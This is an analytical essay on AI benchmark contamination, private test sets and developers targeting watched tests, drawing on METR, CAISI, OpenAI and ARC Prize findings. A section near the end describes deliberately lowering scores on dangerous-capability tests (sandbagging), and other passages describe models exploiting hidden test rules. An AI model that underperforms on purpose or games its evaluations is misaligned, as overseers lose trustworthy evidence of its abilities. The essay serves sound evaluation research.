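A model that can solve 40% of the questions without having seen them would have to memorise a quarter of the public set to gain 15 points. Even then, the measured gap would be less than 15 points about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. Memorising a tenth of the public set would add six points, enough to decide many comparisons between firms, but the check would detect it only about one time in eight.

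Adding private items helps, but the size of the public set limits the improvement:

| Private items, with 250 public ones | Standard error, in points | Gap that stands out, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6 | 15 |
| 250 | 4.4 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Unlimited | 3.1 | 6 |

Large gaps can also appear by luck when a tester checks many models. If 20 clean models are tested and their chance errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will score suspiciously higher on the public items. A tester should therefore treat a single large gap as a reason to investigate, perhaps with one of the other checks, before accusing a developer.

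### METR's comparison of public and private tasks

METR ran a check of this kind in March 2026 on the enlarged task suite it had introduced in January. The suite has three groups of tasks. For some, both the task and a solution are public, although METR asks developers not to train on them:

| Group | Kind of task | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Single steps that take a person seconds | 1 of 66 |
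| HCAST | Mostly software work, from minutes to many hours | 28 of 157 |
| RE-Bench | Long AI research tasks | 5 of 5 |

METR recalculated each model's time horizon with the 34 public tasks removed. Most horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, and some went up. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

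Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on four of the five tasks:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting how a model's performance grows with size | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a damaged model | 50% | 100% |

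Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. In RE-Bench tasks, an agent has to optimise something, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimisation tasks in Anthropic's report on the model. METR concluded that the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

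METR's explanation is plausible. Every RE-Bench task is public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole kind of work, and any model that is unusually good at that work will do worse. The private tasks are therefore not a matched control. The lower figure is also well within the original margin of error. But METR's explanation relies partly on Anthropic's own tests, and simple checks for memorisation can miss reworded material. New, unpublished optimisation tasks would be a better test.

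The small changes for the other models are also weaker evidence than they look, because the public tasks make up only 15% of the suite and a horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. A model could have memorised several easier public tasks without much change in its horizon. Comparing success rates on public and private tasks of similar length would be a more direct check.

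The horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks. Comparisons that use the 80% figures are therefore more sensitive to which tasks METR includes.

### Other counts of exposed tasks

Outsiders had already questioned how much of METR's original suite was private. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) pointed out that METR labels its tasks by how exposed they are, and that many were not fully private. METR's Thomas Kwa replied with a count of the tasks under each label. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin made a separate estimate by matching METR's task families (groups of related tasks) with the exposure ratings in an earlier paper.

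| Count | What it covers | Solution public | Only the problem public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 91 tasks, original suite | 35 (38%) | 22 (24%) |
| Witkin | 35 HCAST families, original suite | 11 (31%) | 10 (29%) |
| METR | 157 HCAST tasks, enlarged suite | 28 (18%) | Not given |

Kwa's 35 tasks include 18 that METR had marked as especially easy to memorise. The two counts of the original suite agree fairly well, even though one is of tasks and the other is of families. METR's later figure is lower because it covers a different set of tasks, and it leaves out tasks that are public without a solution.

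RE-Bench shows how uncertain the labels "public" and "private" are. In 2025 METR's Megan Kinniment classed it as having public problems and private solutions, because METR keeps the solutions in compressed archives that web scrapers are unlikely to read. But METR's 2026 count lists the solutions as public. abstractapplic adds that even "fully private" means private as far as METR knows, since a contributor could have used the same idea elsewhere.

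Witkin argues that public solutions are almost certainly in the training data of leading models and have inflated their results unevenly. The solutions probably are in the data, but the deliberate-contamination experiment shows that including them doesn't necessarily raise a score. METR found no general drop in results when it removed the public tasks. This is evidence against a large effect, but the check is too weak to rule out a moderate one.

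Using only fully private tasks would avoid the dispute but leave METR with very little data. When abstractapplic tried this, the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks moved years later, to 2039. METR staff replied that abstractapplic had also removed the shortest tasks, which were private but belonged to another group. With those tasks restored, the delay shrank to about half a year for a trend based on every model and two years for one based only on models since GPT-4o.

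Kwa calculated how much uncertainty the stricter choice adds. Cutting 170 tasks to 32 makes the margin of error about 2.3 times as wide. The 32 are also too hard for models older than GPT-4, so the trend covers only a third of the original period, which makes its slope about three times as uncertain. Together, the two effects make the margin of error on the speed of progress nearly seven times as wide. Kwa wrote that METR would have liked 170 high-quality private tasks but had no time to build them.

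## Whether developers aim at watched tests, and the effect on comparisons between firms

Contamination checks can show that a model was trained on a test's questions, but not whether its developer intended this. They also miss several ways a developer can aim at a test without using its questions.

### Four kinds of conduct

A developer that wants to look good on a well-known test can train on the test's items or similar material, base its research priorities on the test, or publish only flattering results.

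A private test set keeps developers from training on its questions for as long as the questions stay private. Test-targeted training is still possible, because a tester has to tell readers what a score measures. That description, with a few sample questions, is enough for a developer to start writing practice material.

A developer may choose its priorities based on a test without ever writing questions that resemble those in the test. For example, it might move staff to coding because coding leaderboards get attention. Its model then really improves at coding, and a coding test ranks it correctly. But a reader who treats the coding score as a measure of general ability will underrate a rival that put the same effort into law or medicine.

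In selective reporting, a developer runs many tests and publishes only the results where its model does well, without changing the model. An independent tester can avoid this by choosing its tests before seeing any results and publishing them all.

| Conduct | What the developer needs | Do private items block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test's items | The items | Yes, while they stay private |
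| Test-targeted training | The topic, the format and a few examples | No |
| Setting research priorities by the test | Knowledge of what the test covers | No |
| Reporting only flattering tests | Results from several tests | No, but a list fixed in advance does |

### Contractors and a coding leaderboard

The most direct public evidence of intent concerns xAI, which makes the Grok models. In July 2025 Business Insider described contractor projects meant to raise Grok 3's rank on a coding leaderboard, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. A platform owned by Scale AI allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena, where visitors vote on web pages built by AI models.

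The chief executive of LMArena, which runs that leaderboard, said collecting data through contractors was a normal part of developing a model. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, replied that incentives may distort real progress when companies plan their work around a prestigious leaderboard.

This account is second-hand, and the claim about the prompts is an allegation. If the account is right, the training was explicitly aimed at the test, and most other evidence includes no such statement of purpose. Hiding the questions would not have prevented this, because WebDev Arena's visitors write their own prompts. The effect on the ranking would depend on whether Grok became better at building web pages in general and whether its rivals bought similar data.

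### Familiarity with ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI's rules allow developers to train on the public tasks. Chollet and colleagues say the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-2 are meant to show the format and let models learn the basic concepts behind the puzzles. It is harder to determine how much this training raises scores on the hidden tasks.

Contestants have shown that aiming at a test can raise scores a lot. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the team that won the 2025 competition used computer-generated puzzles and further training during the test. Its model had only 4 billion parameters, yet solved 24% of the fully private tasks. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model without extra software, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The team had openly built its system for one kind of puzzle, and nobody had leaked the private tasks to the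 team.

Commercial models also show signs of familiarity with the tests. Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, and the Foundation's instructions mention neither the test's name nor any colours. Yet while solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, matching ARC-AGI's colour code. It almost certainly learned the code in training.

ARC Prize believes this familiarity is helping models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but doesn't know how much, or whether developers prepared their models on purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI results for new models in 2025, so they had a motive. But 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the winners published their code, so a model could easily have picked up the format from ordinary web data.

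For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation says its official leaderboard will discount gains from direct targeting as far as possible. For the harness, it can do this by giving every model the same short instructions and no tools. In an early trial, the Foundation hired researchers to write harnesses for three public games, then ran them on the other public games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another game. Neither game was among the original three, so the benefit of targeted software carried over unpredictably.

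The Foundation has no similar control over training. A company could train a model on millions of imitation games and offer it through the same general API as any other model, and the tester would see only the higher score.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because leading models had memorised parts of it and many of the tasks were faulty.

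OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, which it chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. Some of the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing a fix, while others checked for features missing from the task description.

These faults give an advantage to models that have already seen the tasks. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the test, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The top score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. When scores are this close to 83.6%, a model can gain more by remembering what the hidden tests require than by programming better. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it.

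OpenAI did not accuse any company of deliberately training on the test. It pointed out that the tasks come from popular open-source projects, which makes exposure hard for any developer to avoid.

Its recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also had problems. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If no model could pass a broken task by ability, the highest fair score would be about 70%. Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than that even in Cursor's restricted run, but some broken tasks may let wrong solutions pass, which would raise the highest fair score.

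### The innocent explanations

Most of this evidence has an innocent explanation. Developers train on public code because models learn programming from it, whether or not a test draws on it. They also pay contractors for examples of good web pages because customers want them. A leaderboard that reflects what customers want will resemble this training data even if nobody at the company looks at it.

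Modern models are trained on a wide range of tasks, which makes accidental overlap with public tests more likely. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training the model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in hundreds of fields at once. A company that needs so many practice tasks will probably buy or generate some that resemble a public test or come from the same source.

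This may explain Schaeffer and Räuker's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned rules that appear only in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests. It is a less comfortable explanation than the one for open-source code, because the model must have been exposed to those tests or something derived from them. But a contractor or an automated process could have copied the tests without Moonshot's knowledge.

A test's makers may even want developers to use it to choose research priorities. ARC Prize argues that the best benchmarks come from teams that want to drive progress, and it hopes its own will guide the field. A company that studies unfamiliar puzzles because of ARC-AGI is doing what ARC Prize intended.

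An accidental leak distorts a ranking as much as a deliberate one, though intent matters for deciding whom to blame. Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro's 7.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to about five tasks out of 63. In the later repeat of Schaeffer and Räuker's study, K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule while working on nine of 63 tasks, so exposure could account for the whole lead.

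### Whether developers can aim at METR's tasks

METR's time horizons attract a lot of attention, and critics have argued that developers could easily raise them. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. A published appendix describes each task's topic, and most of the 14 involve hacking contests or training machine-learning models.

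A developer could read METR's task descriptions and order similar practice tasks from a data vendor. Solving two more of the 14 tasks in that range would raise a model's success rate there by 14 percentage points, enough to lengthen its time horizon noticeably. This could happen even with METR's fully private tasks, because METR can publish a description of a task's subject while keeping the task itself secret.

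The critics argued that METR measures the skills companies are working hardest to improve, so its trend may not hold in other areas. They did not claim that developers were aiming at the test. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve at programming and machine learning anyway.

Removing the public tasks left most horizons almost unchanged. This checks for the effect of leaked items, but it would not detect training on similar material, which would help on the private tasks too.

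Results from other fields are more informative. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR also found similar exponential growth in several other fields. If companies had improved only at METR's tasks, the other fields should not show similar growth. The large differences in level, however, support the critics' warning against treating a software horizon as a measure of general ability.

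METR's choice of tasks has a similar effect. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. Scores on these tasks will tend to rise quickly even if developers ignore the tasks.

Comparisons between firms can mislead if one company prepares for these subjects more than another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much a single subject can matter. It solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of those that take two to four, and METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The longer group had only about six tasks, mostly hacking contests. One critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model to hack because the skill is dangerous. No direct evidence supports this, but if it is true, a safety decision made the model look less capable in general.

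The larger suite of January 2026 reduced this problem, but METR (2026) acknowledged that it still contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. A handful of tasks could therefore still decide a close comparison. In March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often makes results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a modest lead for one firm means little, even if no developer has aimed at the test.

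METR also takes care not to fit its own software to the test. It adjusts each model's harness on a small set of development tasks, then measures the model on a separate, larger set.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and held-out tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, reports public and held-out results together. The two held-out tests are ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI also ran six public tests and a hacking test built from 285 challenges on a training site.

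| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek minus Opus, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held out** | | | | | |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% | −17 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | −16 |
| **Not held out** | | | | | |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | −5 |
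| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | −1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | +5 |
| **DeepSeek's own selection** | | | | | About level |

DeepSeek V4 trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 16.5 points on the held-out tests and by 14 points on the hacking test, but leads by an average of 0.7 points on the other six tests.

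The choice of tests can change which model leads. DeepSeek trails Opus by about five points over all nine tests, but leads slightly when three are left out. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid bad results, since it had no access to PortBench or to ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks and couldn't have reported results on them. CAISI fixed its full list of tests in advance, but it was selective too in the chart it set against DeepSeek's figures, which shows only the tests on which DeepSeek lagged.

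The estimated eight-month lag also depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It gives equal weight to each of five fields, and to each test within a field. Applied to the nine tests in the table, this would put half of the total weight on the three where DeepSeek does worst. CAISI's estimate used 16 benchmarks, so the shares may differ. Equal weighting is reasonable, but the lag would be much smaller for a reader who mainly wants help with science or mathematics.

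### Explanations for DeepSeek's gap

If DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests more than American firms had, the model should fall behind comparable American models on held-out tests. It falls behind Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model with a similar overall rating. DeepSeek's model is ahead of GPT-5.4 mini by one point on SWE-bench Verified and three points on PortBench. Either OpenAI tuned its small model just as much, or something else explains the gap between the two weaker models and the two stronger ones.

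Harder tasks could partly explain the pattern. All four models score between 93% and 96% on PUMaC 2024, which leaves almost no room for a gap. Under the Rasch model, which accounts for difficulty, one AI model's odds of success should be the same multiple of another's on every test. But Opus 4.6's odds are about 1.1 times DeepSeek's on GPQA-Diamond and 2.0 times on ARC-AGI-2, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

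The two software tests make a closer comparison. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified compress its scores, since even an excellent programmer fails them. Suppose that every model failed the 16.4% of tasks that OpenAI found faulty, and count only the rest:

| Odds of success, as a multiple of DeepSeek V4's | SWE-bench Verified, all tasks | SWE-bench Verified, faulty tasks left out | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
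| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the faulty tasks left out, the public test and the held-out test agree closely. The calculation is rough because models probably pass some of the faulty tasks, PortBench gives partial credit, and GPT-5.5 is so near the ceiling that one point either way changes its figure a lot. Even so, the calculation shows that DeepSeek's poor result on PortBench can be explained without any special tuning to SWE-bench Verified. It can't rule out tuning that all the developers did to a similar extent.

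Different skills probably explain much of what remains. DeepSeek does well on questions with short answers and less well on long tasks in which a model has to act, observe and correct itself. CAISI had found the same pattern in November 2025 when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot, on established benchmarks:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 89.8% |
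| GPQA (science) | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2% | 63.0% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0% | 73.5% |

Kimi's largest gap, 33.5 points, is on Cybench, which is public. GPT-5 looked up a few Cybench answers, but correcting for that would remove at most about 7.5 points. A model can therefore lag badly on some public tests and hardly at all on others, even when none of the questions are held out.

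The test setup probably doesn't explain all of DeepSeek's gap. CAISI ran the model on its own rented hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score. That check would reveal a badly installed model, but not a harness that suits American models better, because GPQA-Diamond doesn't use one. However, DeepSeek did just as badly on ARC-AGI-2, which is a plain puzzle test. Luck isn't a good explanation either. The gap between DeepSeek and Opus on the 120 puzzles is 17 points, with a standard error of about six.

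The ARC-AGI-2 result has another weakness as evidence against DeepSeek. American companies regularly report ARC-AGI scores, while DeepSeek's report on V4 does not include ARC-AGI-2. If the American companies trained on more such puzzles, their models would also do better on the semi-private tasks, and the gap would partly reflect that preparation. Because the tasks are only semi-private, some may also have leaked. PortBench is the fairer comparison because CAISI had not published a detailed description of it, so developers had much less to aim at.

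### Kimi K3's results on hacking

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it described the model as behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models it had tested. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), who co-founded Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, thought some of the model's weaknesses looked like they came from "benchmaxxing". The commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practice, and estimated that it was about six months behind the best closed models.

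A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. They used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model is given one of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and tries to build a working attack. They also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

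| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

GLM-5.2 had been the strongest open-weights model at hacking. The Decoder reports that it achieved no full takeovers. The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

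These results show that Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than Moonshot's general claim might suggest, but they don't test for benchmaxxing, because ExploitBench is public and the assessors had no matched set of hidden tasks. The gap shows only that strong results on Moonshot's chosen tests did not extend to hacking.

The Decoder suggests distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) as a possible cause. A model trained this way could be weak at hacking if the stronger model refuses to write attacks and so supplies no examples to learn from.

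The setup may also have held Kimi K3 back. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and they limited each attempt on the network to 100 million tokens. Zvi notes that Kimi K3 tends to use far more tokens than its American rivals, so it may have run out sooner. But a token limit can't easily explain why it failed to take full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

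Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, complicates the suspicion of benchmaxxing. It is a further-trained version of K3 and was released in October 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. The same Kimi model stated hidden rules from Terminal-Bench. Exposure to a test is therefore a reason to distrust a model's score on that test, but not a sign that the model will do badly on new ones.

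### When a low score is an advantage

Developers normally want high scores, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. The same kind of test may measure both commercially useful and dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents software engineering as worth measuring accurately, partly because it was a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's safety policy. A high score could therefore help sell a model but also bring it closer to restrictions.

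A developer in this position could train a model to fail questions it recognises from a known test. Suppose the model can solve a share *p* of such questions, and the developer trains it to fail a share *s* of the published ones, chosen without regard to difficulty. It then scores (1 − *s*)*p* on the published set and *p* on a matched hidden set, so the public-private gap is −*sp*. With *p* = 0.60 and *s* = 0.25, the model scores 45% on the published questions and 60% on the hidden ones. Testers who look only for unusually high public scores would miss this gap.

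If a model has been trained to do badly only on particular questions it recognises, unseen questions will expose this. They are less useful if the developer has trained the model to do badly on a whole subject, because it will fail the unseen questions too. A tester may be able to recover a suppressed ability by training the model further, but this requires the weights or the developer's help. If the developer has removed the ability rather than suppressed it, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, a low score is accurate.

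Refusals also distort comparisons between firms, because a model that declines to attack a computer gets the same score as one that can't. UK AISI and CAISI therefore tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. Had the American models' safeguards been left on, the more cautious companies' models would have looked less capable.

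CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, document no case of a developer deliberately lowering a score, but this is little reassurance because none of them compared a model's results on known questions with its results on a matched unseen set. The best-known case comes from the car industry, where Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

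## What secrecy costs and how testers can earn trust

Outsiders can't check a private test of AI models the way researchers checked Volkswagen's cars. They see only the scores and whatever the tester tells them about the questions, so they have to take the rest on trust.

### The case against private tests

Outsiders can't find mistakes in an answer key if they can't read the questions. Suppose 30% of the answers in a key are wrong and no model matches a wrong one. Models that can solve 90% and 80% of the questions then score 63% and 56%. The lead shrinks from ten points to seven, but the better model still comes first. The order can change if the mistakes favour one company. For example, if a tester used one company's model to help write the key, that model would get credit for repeating its own mistakes.

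Owners of private tests do find errors, but it can take them a long time. Epoch AI had corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems by June 2026, when the test was 19 months old.

A score can also be wrong because of how the tester ran the model. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token limits. Readers can allow for this because other testers run the same public test. Nobody else runs PortBench, CAISI's private software test, so readers couldn't tell if its scores were low for the same reasons.

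Outsiders may not even know what a private test measures. In its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI described PortBench in one sentence and said it would publish a fuller description later. That sentence leaves out which programming languages the test covers, how large the programs are and how partial credit works.

The choice of questions can also bias a comparison in someone's favour. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that test designers may cherry-pick examples, intentionally or not. Rivals can look for signs of this in a public test, but when the test is private, readers have to consider who paid for it and who benefits from the result.

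Critics have raised this last objection against CAISI. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private tests it had built with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI's announcement included a statement that its parent, the Commerce Department, would ensure "continued U.S. leadership in AI". Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "advocacy research" that protected American companies, and complained that nobody could reproduce or verify the "secret benchmarks". Hartford makes openly available models himself, so he has a stake in the argument too.

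He also objected that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. That is at least partly wrong, because one of the four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public. Readers can check this objection because CAISI named the models it tested, but they can't check his complaint about the private tests.

The report on DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 drew a similar response from ollin, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. In ollin's view, DeepSeek had tuned its model well for public tests, and the model was less generally intelligent than GPT-5.5. But ollin wrote that a less charitable reader could say American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". Even a tester trying to be fair could bias the result by overlooking more bugs when running some models than others, and ollin wouldn't be surprised if a Chinese-led comparison reached the opposite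 conclusion.

GPT-5.5 came first or tied for first on all nine tests, including the public ones, so its lead doesn't depend on secret questions. ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government. ollin also counted CAISI's hacking test as private, but CAISI doesn't list it as held out. The suspicion is more reasonable about the size of DeepSeek's lag, because PortBench contributes to the eight-month estimate and only CAISI can run it.

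Testers can also withhold information other than the questions. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, which is public, but Shen reported that the American models in the comparison were unnamed. An outsider could run ExploitBench on Kimi K3 to check its 32% score, but could not check the American average of 76% without knowing which models to run.

### What OpenAI found in a public test

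Publishing a test's questions lets outsiders find faults that its makers missed. OpenAI had recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, but in July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the test's 731 public tasks.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the grading tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined each flagged task with access to the project's code, so they could run the tests and study how models had failed. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken.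 The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

Most of the faults make correct work fail, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. Other tasks have grading tests that are too weak, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers thought weak tests were the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents thought so in 4.1%.

If the engineers are right, only about 25% of the tasks can fail a correct solution, so the highest score a model could reach by ability is closer to 75% than to the 70% estimated earlier. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which put them above that limit. A correct solution may still pass some of the broken tasks by luck, so the high scores don't prove that models had seen the hidden requirements, but they are a good reason to check whether they had.

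OpenAI had an interest in the result of its SWE-Bench Pro audit, because the benchmark ranks its models against those of its competitors. It published the audit on 8 July, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The tasks are public, so a competitor that disagrees can examine them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

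SWE-Bench Pro also has tasks from private code. If Scale AI built them in the same way, they probably contain similar faults, but outsiders can't count those faults. The owner of a private test could still copy OpenAI's method. OpenAI says AI models have made such faults much easier to find. An owner could run open-weights models on its own machines so that no other company saw the questions.

### Private questions and a public design

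Truong and colleagues argue that testers can preserve secrecy and still earn trust by keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. The content consists of the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design covers the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that scores reflect that ability.

The argument for the private half draws on economic models in which the tester first chooses a test and the developer then decides where to spend its effort. Braverman and Garg proved in 2020 that some randomness in scoring is necessary for the best balance between accurate results and the effort people spend on changing their scores. Drawing questions from a pool provides this randomness only if the pool is hidden, since a developer that knew which questions were coming would face none.

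Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied a tester that hides how much each part of the test counts. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort, and each unit adds 1.1 points in coding or 1 point in mathematics. If the two subjects count equally, the developer gets its best combined score, 5.5, by putting everything into coding, while an even split gives 5.25. Suppose instead the tester announces that it will choose at random whether coding counts for 80% or 20%. Putting everything into coding then gives either 8.8 or 2.2, while an even split gives either 5.4 or 5.1. Putting everything into coding still gives a slightly higher score on average, but a cautious developer will split its effort.

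AI companies may not be that cautious. If first place brings far more publicity than third, a company may prefer to gamble on 8.8.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical models count against secrecy. In one, judging people by a hidden rule is less accurate than judging them by an open one if the rule's maker doesn't know what they believe about it. In another, people who share information about a hidden rule learn more than others and improve more. Similarly, a company that has put dozens of AI models through a private test may know much more about it than a newcomer. Openness also has advantages when developers respond to a test by improving their models rather than gaming it.

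The line between content and design is unclear for scoring. Truong and colleagues count the rule for combining results as content, and think Chatbot Arena's public rating formula encourages companies to optimise for it. But they also want testers to publish how they derive their scores. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is a good argument for publishing the rule, because readers need to know the weights to judge how much the eight-month lag depends on them.

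### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues compare five tests, none of which fully matches their proposal:

| Test | Questions | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the American college admissions exam | Confidential while in use | Detailed specifications and studies of what scores predict | Its security assumes that test takers forget |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Withheld, often even afterwards | Published protocols and error analyses | Outsiders know little about the specific tasks |
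| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Private | Broad subjects public, details hidden | Outsiders can't verify scores, and Scale AI also supplies training data |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from visitors | Ranking method and much of the data public | Large companies can test many variants and receive more data |
| HELM, Stanford University's set of language-model tests | Almost all public | 42 scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, all documented | Developers can train on the questions |

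The College Board, which runs the SAT, publishes studies of how well scores predict students' later university grades. Such studies let outsiders check a hidden test without seeing it. If the scores predict something that everyone can observe, the answer key can't be badly wrong. CAISI could publish similar studies for PortBench, testing whether models with high scores also produce more reliable software in ordinary projects.

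A hidden answer key is easier to accept in face recognition than in most AI tests, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. It is partly a matter of judgement whether a chatbot gave a good answer or an agent designed a good experiment, so outsiders have more reason to ask how the tester decided.

SEAL's secrecy is harder to accept because Scale AI also supplies training data to the developers whose models it ranks. If its staff write both the training examples and the test questions, the two may resemble each other, which would give paying customers an advantage even if nobody leaked a question. SEAL excludes models that may have seen its prompts through an API, but this wouldn't prevent that advantage.

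### When the design is enough to prepare with

Developers can learn what to practise from a test's published design. Truong and colleagues' proposal would not have stopped the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize from doing this, for example, because the team needed only the public tasks and knowledge of the format.

Publishing a test's design is safest when the test samples widely from real work, and riskiest when the test is so narrow that its description nearly tells a company how to write the questions. If a coding test draws on every kind of work programmers do, a company that practises for it will make its model better at programming, and the model's higher score will be accurate. But if every question is a small coloured grid, the model can improve at grids without improving at much else.

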